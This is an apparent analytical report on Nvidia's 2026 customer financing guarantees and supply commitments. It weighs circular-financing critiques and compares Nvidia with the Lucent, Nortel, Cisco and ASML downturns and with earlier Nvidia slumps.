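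The most Nvidia could have to pay under its guarantees rose by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). It was also considering billions of dollars in credit support for a data centre that Nscale, a neocloud, plans for Anthropic.

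Some published totals make the credit look larger than it is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a total that matches all of Nvidia's commitments and guarantees in the summer, but $279 billion of that was promises to Nvidia's suppliers, not credit to customers. Lee reached $301 billion for October by adding unpaid bills, guarantees, and cloud and lease commitments. But in July, about half of the cloud and lease commitments were for capacity that Nvidia planned to use for its own research and development.

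### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these deals "circular financing" because money that Nvidia gives its customers comes back to it as revenue. They argue that Nvidia's sales are therefore higher than customers could afford on their own. If those customers failed, Nvidia would lose sales and investments and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, says that in the July quarter Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25%. He argues that these other buyers needed financing, so Nvidia gave them longer to pay. He also counts Nvidia's $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips.

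Nvidia says it gave the longer payment terms to customers with investment-grade credit ratings, which can usually borrow elsewhere. If so, the 15-day rise is weak evidence that customers are short of money. But Nvidia's direct customers include server builders, and a builder with a good credit rating may be buying for a neocloud with a poor one. The investments, guarantees and rent-back deals are better evidence for the critics, because Nvidia says it offers such support to customers with weak credit.

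Nvidia's main defence is that these customers have enough demand but lack credit. It says it will focus on sites where demand can last for several generations of its equipment. The defence is reasonable for a neocloud with full data centres. Lenders usually want years of accounts, and a company founded three years ago can't supply them, however many customers it has.

The argument is weaker for an AI lab that pays for computing with investors' money. The lab may use every chip it can get and still charge its customers less than it spends on computing. In that case its demand for chips is real, but it lasts only as long as investors, including Nvidia, keep funding it.

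Nvidia also argues that other customers could use the chips if a borrower failed. In late 2026 they probably could, because chips are scarce and even old ones rent for high prices. But borrowers are most likely to fail when AI demand is weak, which is also when repossessed chips are worth much less. Customers who rent those chips also don't need to buy new ones, so Nvidia could recover part of its loan but lose a sale.

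Its third argument is that outside lenders judge each deal. They do, but a lender with a guarantee from Nvidia mostly needs to know whether Nvidia can pay, so the lender's approval is little evidence of the tenant's ability to pay. Loans that Nvidia doesn't guarantee, such as those a neocloud takes out to buy its chips, are better evidence, unless a rent-back promise covers most of the risk.

The critics' point applies to only part of Nvidia's sales. Hyperscalers can pay for chips with income from their other businesses. The labs that Nvidia supports should provide only about a quarter of its sales in fiscal 2028, and other investors and paying users will cover some of what those labs spend. Still, losing a quarter of its sales would be enough to turn Nvidia's fast growth into slow growth.

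### What has to go right for customers to repay

Suppose customers normally buy $100 of chips a quarter, but their income now covers only $80. Nvidia lends them the other $20 each quarter for a year, so its sales stay at $100. If their income then rises to $120, they can repay $20 a quarter for a year and still buy $100 of chips.

If the customers' income stays at 80, Nvidia eventually has to stop lending. Its sales then drop to 80, or to 60 for a year if the customers spend 20 of their income repaying what they owe. The credit delays the fall by a year and may make it deeper.

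Nvidia could afford to lend for quite a long time. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter through dividends and share buybacks, according to NVIDIA, and could use some of that money for credit. Selling on credit also costs it less cash than the sale price. At its current margin, Nvidia spent about $12 billion to supply the $47.5 billion of equipment it sold to non-hyperscale data centre customers that quarter. Accounting rules may limit this lending before a shortage of cash does, since Nvidia can't keep recording sales to customers that probably won't pay.

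Whether a neocloud can repay its loans depends on how much of its capacity it rents out. Suppose one borrows $10 billion to buy chips, at 9% interest over four years. It needs about $4.1 billion a year, of which $3.1 billion goes to the lender and $1 billion to power, buildings and staff. It earns $5 billion a year if all its capacity is rented. Nvidia has promised to pay for up to a quarter of the capacity if nobody else wants it.

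| Capacity rented by others | Rent from others | Paid by Nvidia | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion | Repays the loan |
| 60% | $3 billion | $1.25 billion | $4.25 billion | Just repays the loan |
| 40% | $2 billion | $1.25 billion | $3.25 billion | Defaults |

Without Nvidia's promise, the neocloud would also default at 60%. Paying $1.25 billion a year for four years would cost Nvidia $5 billion, less than the $7.5 billion of gross profit it made on the chips. Nvidia's high margin would cover the cost of the promise, which helps explain why it is willing to make it. But the example assumes that rents hold for four years while newer chips arrive, and a 20% drop would make the neocloud default at 60% even with the promise.

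The Ohio site needs far more income. If its equipment costs about $170 billion and lasts five years, recovering the cost of the chips alone would take $34 billion a year. Rent would add about $5 billion a year if the $105 billion limit on the guarantee roughly equals 20 years of rent. OpenAI's users and investors would therefore have to provide nearly $40 billion a year for this site, before electricity, staff and interest.

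### If the AI labs' revenue disappoints

The effect on Nvidia would probably appear first in the value of its shares in other companies. Nvidia's gains on these shares were $15.9 billion in the April quarter and $7.8 billion in the July quarter, together about a sixth of its pre-tax profit for the half-year. Lower valuations for the labs would turn the gains into losses, although Nvidia would lose no cash until it sold the shares.

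Nvidia would next have to pay for idle neocloud capacity. Even if it had to pay everything it has promised under the AI cloud agreements, it would owe no more than $8 billion in any year through fiscal 2031. Customers might also take longer to pay for chips they had already received.

Nvidia's guarantee obligations in Ohio begin in phases as the buildings become ready, with the first due in fiscal 2029. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, Nvidia might owe nothing on the site, but it would lose chip sales that are worth more to it than the guarantee could cost. Even at the low end of Nvidia's revenue estimate for the site, one generation of equipment would earn it a gross profit of about $112 billion at current margins.

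A default would cost Nvidia most soon after the buildings opened, because its exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays the rent. Suppose all the phases had opened and OpenAI stopped paying after five years. If the exposure fell evenly, about $79 billion would remain, spread over 15 years. That is about $5 billion a year, or about $2.6 billion if a new tenant paid half the rent. Nvidia could pay even the full amount, since its net income was $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone.

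That comparison makes Nvidia look safer than it would be, because its profits would also be lower if its largest tenant failed. Still, the guarantees look unlikely to threaten the company. The larger danger is losing orders from the labs and from the cloud companies that had planned to rent to them.

### Lucent and Nortel

Makers of telecoms equipment also lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s. Many borrowers were young companies that wanted to build networks to compete with the old telephone monopolies, and banks were wary of them. By September 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Its annual sales were about $29 billion, excluding businesses it later spun off.

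Nvidia's promises are larger relative to its sales than Lucent's were. Its guarantees, AI cloud agreements and leases for other companies total about $174 billion, using October's figure for the guarantees and July's for the rest. That is about 41% of the $424 billion of revenue it expects in fiscal 2027, compared with 28% for Lucent. Adding its nearly $50 billion of shares in AI labs brings the total to more than half of expected revenue.

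Nvidia's profits are also much larger than Lucent's were. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2000, so its commitments equaled nearly seven years of profit. Nvidia earned $183 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, more than the full $174 billion it has committed. Most of Nvidia's commitments also fall due over many years, and it will owe the largest part only if a tenant defaults.

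One of Lucent's largest borrowers was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, but in April 2001 it refused to advance more money, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Lucent took charges of roughly $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans that fiscal year. Its annual sales fell by almost $17 billion in two years, to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002, so the lost sales hurt it far more than the unpaid loans.

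Nortel, its Canadian rival, promised its customers less credit, yet its sales fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002, so lending can't have been the main cause of the collapse. Both companies had sold equipment for networks that carried much less traffic than their owners had expected, and even the telephone companies that survived cut their orders. The most important difference in Nvidia's case is that its customers were using their chips fully in 2026, but they may not be able to fill the much larger capacity they plan for 2028.

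Winstar also shows how a supplier can get trapped into lending more. Once it has lent a customer several hundred million dollars, refusing the next loan may bankrupt the customer and destroy the value of the earlier loans. The supplier then has a reason to keep lending even after it begins to doubt the customer, and its reported sales to that customer can look healthy until the lending stops.

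## What happens to a chip maker that has promised to buy parts years ahead?

Nvidia has promised far more money to its suppliers than to its customers. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October. These commitments help it deliver on time while demand is strong, but if customers hesitate, Nvidia still has to take the parts or pay for them. Its suppliers can therefore keep selling to it for some time after its customers have cut back.

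### Why Nvidia orders before its customers do

An accelerator can't ship without its processor die, memory, packaging and substrate. If Nvidia reserved these only after receiving final orders, customers would wait a year or more for their chips, and a rival could take the factory slots first.

The wait is longer when a supplier has to add capacity first. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the advanced capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the added capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia therefore had to estimate its needs about 20 months ahead, for a time when even AWS's order for two million GPUs will be complete.

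Suppliers want a contract before they pay for a factory line built for one customer, because the line is worth much less if that customer leaves. Nvidia takes on some of that risk in exchange for reserved production capacity. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, with the extra supply arriving from 2027 through 2028.

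Memory is the largest part of Nvidia's purchase commitments and accounted for most of their $160 billion rise between April and July. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, attributed the commitments mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Nvidia's purchase commitments have grown much faster than its business. In April they equalled about six quarters of its cost of revenue, which is what it spends to supply its products. By October they equalled more than 13 quarters at that quarter's rate. Nvidia expects to grow quickly, so it would use up the parts sooner than that, but it is still committing itself further ahead than it did in the spring.

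### How the delay reaches the parts makers

Suppose Nvidia uses 100 units of parts a quarter and has contracts to buy that many each quarter through the fourth quarter. In the second quarter its customers cut back, and from then on it needs only 60 a quarter. The figures are invented, and the last column leaves out the stock that Nvidia would hold anyway.

| Quarter | Parts Nvidia uses | Parts it buys | Surplus stock at the end |
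|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The parts makers see no effect for three quarters. Then they lose all of Nvidia's business for half a year while it uses up the surplus, although its customers cut their purchases by only 40%. This is a severe case of the bullwhip effect, and the contracts make it worse by letting the surplus build up.

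Actual suppliers would not lose everything, because Nvidia signs contracts of different lengths, and the memory makers and TSMC can sell to other customers. But the delay could last much longer than three quarters. In August, Nvidia published a schedule of its purchase commitments as of 26 July. On that schedule, a fall in its customers' orders in February 2027 would have left it with $175 billion of purchases to make over the following two years.

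### How much revenue the commitments could support

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, and the company forecasts 71% to 72% for the January quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At a margin of 72.5%, costs are 27.5% of revenue, so each $1 billion of costs corresponds to about $3.6 billion of revenue. The table applies that multiple to the July schedule.

| Period | Supply commitments in July | Revenue they could support | Nvidia's revenue outlook |
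|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $335 billion | $246 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $316 billion | About $740 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $320 billion | None published |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $44 billion | None published |

(The $246 billion consists of October's actual revenue and the forecast for January.)

The multiple is only a rough guide. Some of the money reserves capacity that Nvidia may never use, and unused capacity supports no sales. But a dollar spent on memory can support more than $3.60 of revenue, because Nvidia buys other parts for the same machine later.

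The $87 billion for fiscal 2028 covers about 43% of that year's outlook. This understates Nvidia's position, because it was also due to buy the $92 billion in the second half of fiscal 2027, while that half's sales should cost only about $66 billion to supply. That leaves roughly $26 billion for later products or capacity.

In July 2026, Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory and $179 billion of contracted purchases due by the end of fiscal 2028 in January 2028, a total of about $211 billion. The sales it now expects over those 18 months would cost about $270 billion to supply. The inventory and contracted purchases therefore covered at most 78% of that cost, and less if Nvidia wants some stock left for the following year.

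The October total is much larger, but it also matters when the parts are due. Nvidia reported the total on 17 November and put off its formal quarterly report to "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Until then, July's schedule allows a rough estimate. If by October Nvidia had bought half of the $92 billion of parts due in fiscal 2027 and left later dates unchanged, the July contracts would bring another $133 billion of parts by January 2028 and $100 billion after that. The remaining $157 billion of October's total would be new.

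Nvidia needs about $241 billion of supplies to meet its forecasts for late October 2026 to January 2028. If all the new contracts were for delivery in that period, it would have $290 billion coming. If none were, it would have 55% of what it needs. The Kinsus expansion suggests that the actual amount is somewhere in between, since most of the extra capacity will come too late for fiscal 2028.

Whatever the timing, the $390 billion is about $150 billion more than Nvidia needs to meet its published forecasts. To use the excess, it would have to sell more than $500 billion of products in fiscal 2029 and later, beyond what it has publicly forecast.

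### Committed supply is not committed demand

A chip maker's commitments to buy parts affect how many chips it could make and sell, but they don't oblige anyone to buy those chips. Nvidia's customers can generally cancel purchase orders without penalty, while Nvidia often can't cancel its own orders to suppliers. If a customer cancels, Nvidia may still have to pay for the parts.

The commitments are still useful evidence about demand. Kress and her colleagues see customers' plans in more detail than any outsider, and they have committed a great deal of Nvidia's money based on their own forecasts, which should count for more than a confident remark on an earnings call. But customers pad the forecasts they give suppliers in a shortage, so Kress and her colleagues could overestimate demand in good faith.

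Nvidia also has reasons to reserve more than it expects to need. Its rivals Google, Amazon and AMD need the same memory and advanced wafers, so any supply Nvidia books is unavailable to them. Debora Shoquist, who runs Nvidia's operations, calls the supply chain "a strategic advantage". At a gross margin above 70%, being a dollar short of parts can lose Nvidia $2.60 of gross profit, while a dollar of surplus parts loses it at most a dollar.

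Nvidia's $88 billion of commitments for fiscal 2029 corresponds to about $320 billion of sales, far more than the larger announced deals would bring. If AWS's GPU order is worth about $200 billion and AWS takes the GPUs evenly over eight quarters, the last two quarters would bring about $50 billion in fiscal 2029. The first phase of the Ohio campus, due the same year, would bring about $19 billion if the nine phases are equal. Together the two deals would use less than a quarter of the parts. Nvidia must find buyers for the rest among customers whose orders are less certain or don't exist yet.

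### Inventory, then margins, then revenue

Surplus parts can appear in a chip maker's accounts while its revenue is still growing. Suppose Nvidia buys $204 billion of supplies for fiscal 2028, enough to meet its sales forecast of $740 billion, but customers buy only $500 billion of products. Revenue would still rise 18% to a record. Those products would use about $138 billion of supplies, leaving Nvidia with a surplus of $66 billion, twice its inventory in July 2026.

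The surplus reduces profit only when Nvidia decides it can't sell all of it. Accounting rules cap the value of a company's stock at what it expects to sell the stock for, minus the cost of finishing and selling it. The company writes down any excess and counts it as a cost. If Nvidia wrote off half of the $66 billion, its gross margin for the year would fall from 72.5% to 66%. Its revenue would begin to fall only in the next year, if orders stayed low.

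Nvidia's inventory figure doesn't include parts it has promised to buy but not yet received, so a surplus of parts on order can stay out of that figure for months. But if Nvidia has a firm contract for parts it no longer expects to use, it has to record the loss straight away, even if the parts haven't arrived.

Rising inventory is not always a bad sign. Nvidia's inventory grew 22% between April and July 2026 as it built up stock for the Vera Rubin launch, but its cost of revenue also grew 18%, so inventory rose only from about 115 to 119 days of sales, measured at cost. In the example above, the $66 billion surplus alone would equal about 175 days.

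Margins can also fall for other reasons. Nvidia forecasts that its gross margin will drop from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter, which would cost it about $4 billion of gross profit in a quarter of record sales. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its prices for fiscal 2028. The lower margin is more likely due to costlier parts than to weak demand.

A write-down can inflate a chip maker's later profit margins. If Nvidia writes off a chip's full cost and then sells the chip, almost the whole price counts as profit. A margin that recovers after a large charge may therefore partly reflect sales of stock that Nvidia had already written off.

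### The H20 write-down

A sudden shock can upset this pattern, as Nvidia found with the H20, its chip for China. When the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed an export licence, Nvidia was holding finished and unfinished chips and had contracts to buy more parts, all for customers it could no longer supply. It first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The charge for that quarter was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

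NVIDIA's half-year accounts imply a gross margin of about 60.5% in the quarter to April 2025. Without the charge it would have been about 70.7%. Almost all of the loss fell in that quarter. The margin recovered to 72.4% in the July quarter and 73.4% in the October quarter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*.

Nvidia recovered very little of the money. It reversed $180 million of the charge, or 4%, after selling some H20s outside China. The reversal was about 28% of the sale price, close to the usual share of costs in Nvidia's revenue, which suggests that the customer paid near a normal price. By the July quarter of 2026, further reversals were insignificant.

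In the summer of 2025, Nvidia seemed to get another chance to sell H20s in China. The US government agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and some Chinese customers obtained licences. In August, Kress told analysts that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political difficulties eased. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. In November, on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that sizable purchase orders had "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million.

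Some of Nvidia's customers had permission to buy the stock it held, but none were obliged to. The company has since left sales of data centre processors to China out of its quarterly forecasts.

The H20 case was milder than a general slowdown would be. The export rule left Nvidia with stock it couldn't sell as planned for only one product, while every other product was scarce. If AI labs and cloud companies all cut back, Nvidia could be left with surplus stock of its newest systems and no queue of other buyers to raise its revenue.

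The sums at stake are also much larger now. The H20 charge was about 10% of that quarter's revenue. The same share of revenue in the January 2027 quarter would be about $13 billion, and Nvidia would take a charge that large if it wrote off only 3.4% of its October commitments.

### What could limit the loss

Nvidia says it places non-cancellable orders in periods of growth and sometimes pays suppliers deposits, but it has published little else about its supply contracts. It hasn't disclosed how much of the $390 billion falls under either of these terms, or what it would owe for leaving a contract early.

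Nvidia's figure covers both "supply and capacity", and some of these commitments are probably easier to redirect than others. Reserved capacity at a packaging plant can be used for next year's product, but a finished die can go only into the chip it was designed for. Memory is somewhere in between, because newer accelerators generally need newer types.

Suppliers might also agree to deliver later. Nvidia would then avoid surplus stock and spread out its payments, though it would still owe the same total. A memory maker with other customers waiting would have little reason to refuse, since it could sell the parts to them. In a general slowdown it would have few other buyers, so it would have a strong reason to hold Nvidia to the contract.

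Nvidia could also try to resell surplus parts, if its contracts allow it. Rival chip makers would gladly have bought its surplus memory in late 2026, but they would want much less of it after a general fall in demand for AI chips. Substrates made to Nvidia's designs would be hard to resell at any time.

Nvidia could instead finish the chips and sell them for less. Once it has to pay for the parts anyway, almost any price above the cost of assembly is better than scrapping them. But Kress says Nvidia charges its customers the same prices, so a discount on the surplus would probably spread to everything else it sells. In the example with $500 billion of sales, Nvidia would be better off cutting prices to sell all its chips than keeping its price and writing off the surplus, as long as the cut was no more than about a third.

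Supply commitments may keep chip shipments high after demand weakens, because the chip maker has already paid for much of what goes into the chips. Prices, and therefore revenue, are less secure.

Nvidia's profits would absorb a large loss. Its operating income was $77.5 billion in the October quarter, according to NVIDIA. Writing off a tenth of its commitments would cost $39 billion, about half of that quarter's operating income. Writing off all of them would use up five quarters of operating income at that level, but Nvidia would be very unlikely to keep earning that much after a slump severe enough to make the parts worthless.

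## How long did sales hold up in earlier hardware busts?

ASML's sales did not drop sharply until early 2024, more than a year after customers cut their orders for its chip-making machines in late 2022. Cisco's sales fell 30% in the quarter after its customers cut back in December 2000. Nvidia's gaming sales fell more than 40% in the quarter that ended in January 2019, and again in the quarter that ended in July 2022.

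The table shows when customers' orders or purchases began to fall and the first quarter in which the maker's reported sales clearly dropped. It splits Nvidia's 2018–19 slump in two because gamers and cloud companies reduced purchases for different reasons.

| Case | Demand turned | Sales turned | Delay | Orders or stock beforehand | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2000–01 | December 2000 | Quarter to April 2001 | About six weeks | Waits of up to 26 weeks | 30% in one quarter, 36% in two |
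| ASML, 2022–24 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2024 | Five quarters | Backlog of €40.4 billion | 27% in one quarter, then a recovery |
| Nvidia gaming, 2018–19 | Quarter to July 2018 | Quarter to January 2019 | Two quarters | Large stocks at distributors | 46% in one quarter |
| Nvidia data centres, 2018–19 | December 2018 | Quarter to January 2019 | None | No published backlog | About 14% in one quarter |
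| Nvidia gaming, 2022 | Quarter to July 2022 | Quarter to July 2022 | None | Large stocks at distributors | 44% in one quarter, 57% in two |

### Cisco, 2000–01

In 2000 Cisco couldn't keep up with orders for its routers and switches, the machines that direct traffic across the internet and company networks. Late that year it was telling customers that delivery would take 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001).

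Klayman (2001) reported in *Cisco Q2 earnings, sales miss expectations* that Cisco's orders softened in mid-December and stayed soft through January. The telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom were among the large customers that cut their spending that month.

Cisco's revenue rose 3.5% from the previous quarter to $6.75 billion in the quarter ending 27 January 2001. But the regional figures in Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001) imply that sales fell 9% in the Americas and almost 4% across all regions. Total revenue rose only because Cisco subtracted less for deferred revenue, leases and other timing differences, $605 million compared with $1.1 billion the quarter before. Sales before these adjustments therefore began to fall in the same quarter as orders.

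Cisco's revenue fell for two quarters in 2001, to $4.7 billion in the April quarter and $4.3 billion in the July quarter, then rose 3% in the October quarter.

Cisco's 26-week queue protected its sales for about six weeks, partly because its firm backlog was small. In September 2000, Cisco had $3.4 billion of orders due to ship within 90 days, about half a quarter's sales (Cisco, 2001). That figure excluded later deliveries, so the full queue was longer, but customers could cancel their orders without significant penalty.

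Many of those orders were also duplicates. Ian Bell, a former Cisco manager, said in *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) that some customers were "double- and triple-ordering" to get their equipment on time. They placed the same order with several distributors and cancelled the spares.

Erica Plambeck of Stanford and Mor Armony of New York University later modelled the effect of duplicate orders, as MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts* describes. A maker that counts duplicates as real orders overestimates demand. If it counts the cancelled duplicates as lost sales, it also overestimates how impatient its customers are. Both mistakes lead it to build too much capacity, by 20% in one example. The model has only one maker and two distributors, and Plambeck called it "stylized".

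Nobody has published what share of Cisco's orders were duplicates, and real demand also fell. Many internet companies had failed, and some were selling barely used Cisco equipment, giving the remaining customers a cheaper alternative to new machines.

Cisco had also bought parts for sales it never made. Its inventory doubled in six months, to $2.5 billion in January 2001, and its stock of raw materials rose more than sixfold. In the April quarter it took a charge of $2.25 billion for excess inventory and purchase commitments, which cut its gross margin to 6.9%.

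Cisco had reversed a small part of this charge, $187 million, by July, mainly because it settled some purchase commitments for less than expected (Cisco, 2001). It had set aside $329 million for those commitments but paid about $200 million to settle them. Suppliers may therefore accept less than a contract entitles them to, although Cisco's settlements were tiny compared with Nvidia's commitments in 2026.

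### ASML, 2022–24

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. It is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML (2023) reported a record backlog of €40.4 billion at the end of 2022.

ASML's new orders fell from €8.9 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to €6.3 billion in the fourth. ASML (2023) reported orders of €3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and €2.6 billion in the third, 71% less than a year earlier. For the whole of 2023, ASML (2024) reported that orders fell 35%, to €20.0 billion, while sales rose 30%, to €27.6 billion.

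ASML hardly had to use its backlog to sustain sales in 2023, because orders fell from an unusually high level to roughly what it could deliver. Its order figures exclude services, so they should be compared with machine sales alone. In 2022 customers ordered €30.7 billion of machines, twice the €15.4 billion that ASML recorded in machine sales. In 2023 orders fell by a third to €20.0 billion, while machine sales were €21.9 billion. The book-to-bill ratio was therefore about 0.91, and the backlog shrank by only €1.4 billion.

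Some of the 30% growth also came from the timing of revenue. In 2022 ASML shipped some machines before finishing factory tests, and it recorded those sales only after customers accepted the machines. This moved about €3.1 billion of revenue from 2022 into 2023. If ASML had counted it in 2022, sales would have been about €24 billion in both years. This adjustment may overstate the effect of timing, because it ignores any revenue that moved from 2021 into 2022 or from 2023 into 2024.

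In the first quarter of 2024, ASML's sales fell 27% from the previous quarter, to €5.3 billion (ASML, 2024). It sold 66 new machines, down from 113. At the end of 2023 it still had a backlog of €39 billion, about seven quarters of machine sales, so sales probably fell because customers wanted many of their machines later.

The fall in ASML's new orders was brief, and they recovered to €9.2 billion in the last quarter of 2023, more than half of them for EUV machines. ASML (2025) reported sales of €9.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024, and sales for the year were slightly higher than in 2023.

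ASML's backlog was about €35 billion in September 2023, and its machine sales averaged about €5.5 billion a quarter that year. By the backlog formula, ASML could have kept up full sales for about 12 quarters if orders had stayed at their low of €2.6 billion a quarter and customers had taken their machines on ASML's schedule. Orders recovered too soon to test this.

ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders in 2023, because over the previous two years it had delivered far fewer machines to its Chinese customers than they had ordered. When other customers put off deliveries that year, ASML filled the Chinese orders, according to a passage from its annual report quoted by TechPowerUp. A chip maker with a queue of orders can do the same, as Nvidia did when it lost its H20 sales in 2025.

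Long lead times may also have helped ASML's sales hold up. In January 2023, its customers expected the market to recover in the second half of the year. A customer that cancelled a machine might have had to rejoin the back of the queue as the slump ended. Cisco's customers had less to lose by cancelling, because they could turn to another distributor or buy used equipment.

### Nvidia's gaming chips, 2018–19

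Nvidia sells most of its gaming GPUs to companies that make graphics cards and sell them through distributors and shops. Nvidia records the sale long before a gamer buys the card, so its revenue can hold up while unsold cards pile up in warehouses.

In 2017 and early 2018, cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by running calculations, bought many graphics cards. Mining then became less profitable, and by August 2018 Nvidia no longer expected significant sales to miners. Its gaming revenue stayed at about $1.8 billion in both the quarter ending in July and the quarter ending in October.

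Nvidia's gaming revenue then fell 46% in the quarter to January 2019, to $954 million. On the *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), Kress listed leftover stock from the cryptocurrency boom as the first cause. Nvidia's total revenue fell 31%, from $3.18 billion to $2.21 billion, according to TenLinks' *NVIDIA Q4 Revenue Down 31% to $2,205M with $567M Profit* (2019). Gaming accounted for more than four fifths of that decline.

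Unsold stock at distributors can turn a small fall in demand into a much larger fall in a card maker's sales. Suppose gamers buy 100 cards a quarter and miners buy 25. The miners leave, but distributors don't notice and keep buying 125 for two quarters, which leaves them with 50 surplus cards. If they sell that surplus over the next quarter, they need only 50 new cards from the maker. The maker's sales fall 60%, although total demand has fallen only 20%.

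The two-quarter delay in this case therefore did not help Nvidia. A backlog delays a fall in sales because the maker still owes goods to customers. When the delay comes from distributors taking more stock than they can sell, the maker later loses those sales on top of the fall in demand.

### The cloud companies' pause, 2018–19

Nvidia's data centre business also shrank in the quarter to January 2019, for a different reason. Several cloud companies paused their purchases at the end of 2018, and some deals due to close in January were delayed. The Next Platform reported that the slowdown began in late December and was more severe than Nvidia had expected.

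Nvidia's data centre revenue was $679 million in the quarter to January 2019, 12% higher than a year earlier but about 14% lower than in the previous quarter. The pause in spending reached Nvidia's revenue within weeks, and data centre revenue didn't pass its October 2018 level until the quarter to January 2020.

This case is the most similar of those here to a possible slowdown in 2027 or 2028, because the seller is the same and cloud companies are again among the main buyers. But in 2018 Nvidia didn't have a long queue of other customers to take the chips that cloud companies put off buying. Its data centre sales are now about 160 times as large, and its customers order much further ahead.

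### Nvidia's gaming chips, 2022

In May 2022, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $8.1 billion for the quarter ending in July. It reported $6.7 billion, 17% below the forecast. Gaming revenue fell from $3.6 billion in the April quarter to $2.0 billion in the July quarter and $1.6 billion in the October quarter.

Huang said Nvidia's forecasts of gaming sales to final customers had worsened as the quarter went on. Nvidia and its partners cut prices and let distributors sell the stock they already had, so Nvidia shipped fewer chips than gamers were buying. The 2018–19 bust followed the same pattern, but with a two-quarter delay.

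Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion in the July quarter, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need. It had ordered many of those parts during the global chip shortage of 2021, when suppliers asked for orders long in advance. Like Cisco, it had committed to buying supplies during a shortage, and the demand they were meant to meet soon disappeared.

Nvidia's data centre revenue grew about 1% in the same quarter, to $3.8 billion, so its total revenue fell only 19%. Gaming and cloud customers cut back at different times in 2022, whereas they had cut back together in late 2018. Data centres now bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so its other businesses could no longer offset a fall in data centre sales.

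### How well the makers saw the fall coming

Shortly before their sales fell sharply, Cisco and Nvidia both expected much better results than they got. In February 2001, about two months after orders softened, Cisco forecast that revenue in the April quarter would be flat or fall by up to 5%, but it fell 30%. Cisco also forecast growth of about 40% for the year to July, but achieved 18%.

Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, had prided himself on software that tracked orders and stock closely, but it couldn't predict which orders customers would cancel. In April 2001, he said the industry's slowdown might be the fastest ever for one of its size (Cisco, 2001).

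ASML's forecasts were much more accurate. In January 2023, with orders already falling, it predicted that sales would grow by more than 25% that year, and they grew 30%. A year later, it forecast sales of €5.0 billion to €5.5 billion for the first quarter of 2024 and reported €5.3 billion.

ASML knew which customer was waiting for each machine and roughly when it wanted delivery. Cisco had a backlog of cancellable orders, some of them duplicates, and Nvidia's gaming forecasts depended on shoppers it didn't sell to directly. A chip maker's forecast is therefore more reliable when it is based on dated orders from identified customers, and not just on close knowledge of their plans.

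### Why some delays were long and others short

How long sales held up depended less on how long customers had to wait for delivery than on what they would lose by cancelling. Cisco's customers lost almost nothing, while ASML's risked losing their place in line for EUV machines, which only ASML makes. ASML often collects part of the price before delivery, so cancelling could put that money at risk too.

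Making goods to order also helps sales hold up. No one stockpiles EUV machines, so ASML's sales stayed close to what its customers were installing. Gaming cards were standard products that sat in warehouses, and once distributors noticed the surplus, they sold it instead of ordering more.

Competition gives customers an alternative to waiting for a backlogged supplier. Cisco warned investors in 2001 that customers might cancel orders if other manufacturers could deliver sooner. Used equipment also gives customers an alternative, and much more of it comes up for sale when other customers go out of business.

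Having many customers didn't protect Cisco, because telephone companies, internet companies and manufacturers in the United States all cut back within a few months. No customer accounted for as much as a tenth of its sales. ASML relies on a small number of large chip makers. Its customers also delayed machines at about the same time as one another, but the large ones were profitable and expected to need the machines eventually.

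### What AI accelerators share with these cases

In late 2026, accelerators are as scarce as ASML's machines were in 2022, but customers can generally cancel a purchase order for free, which makes the terms more like Cisco's.

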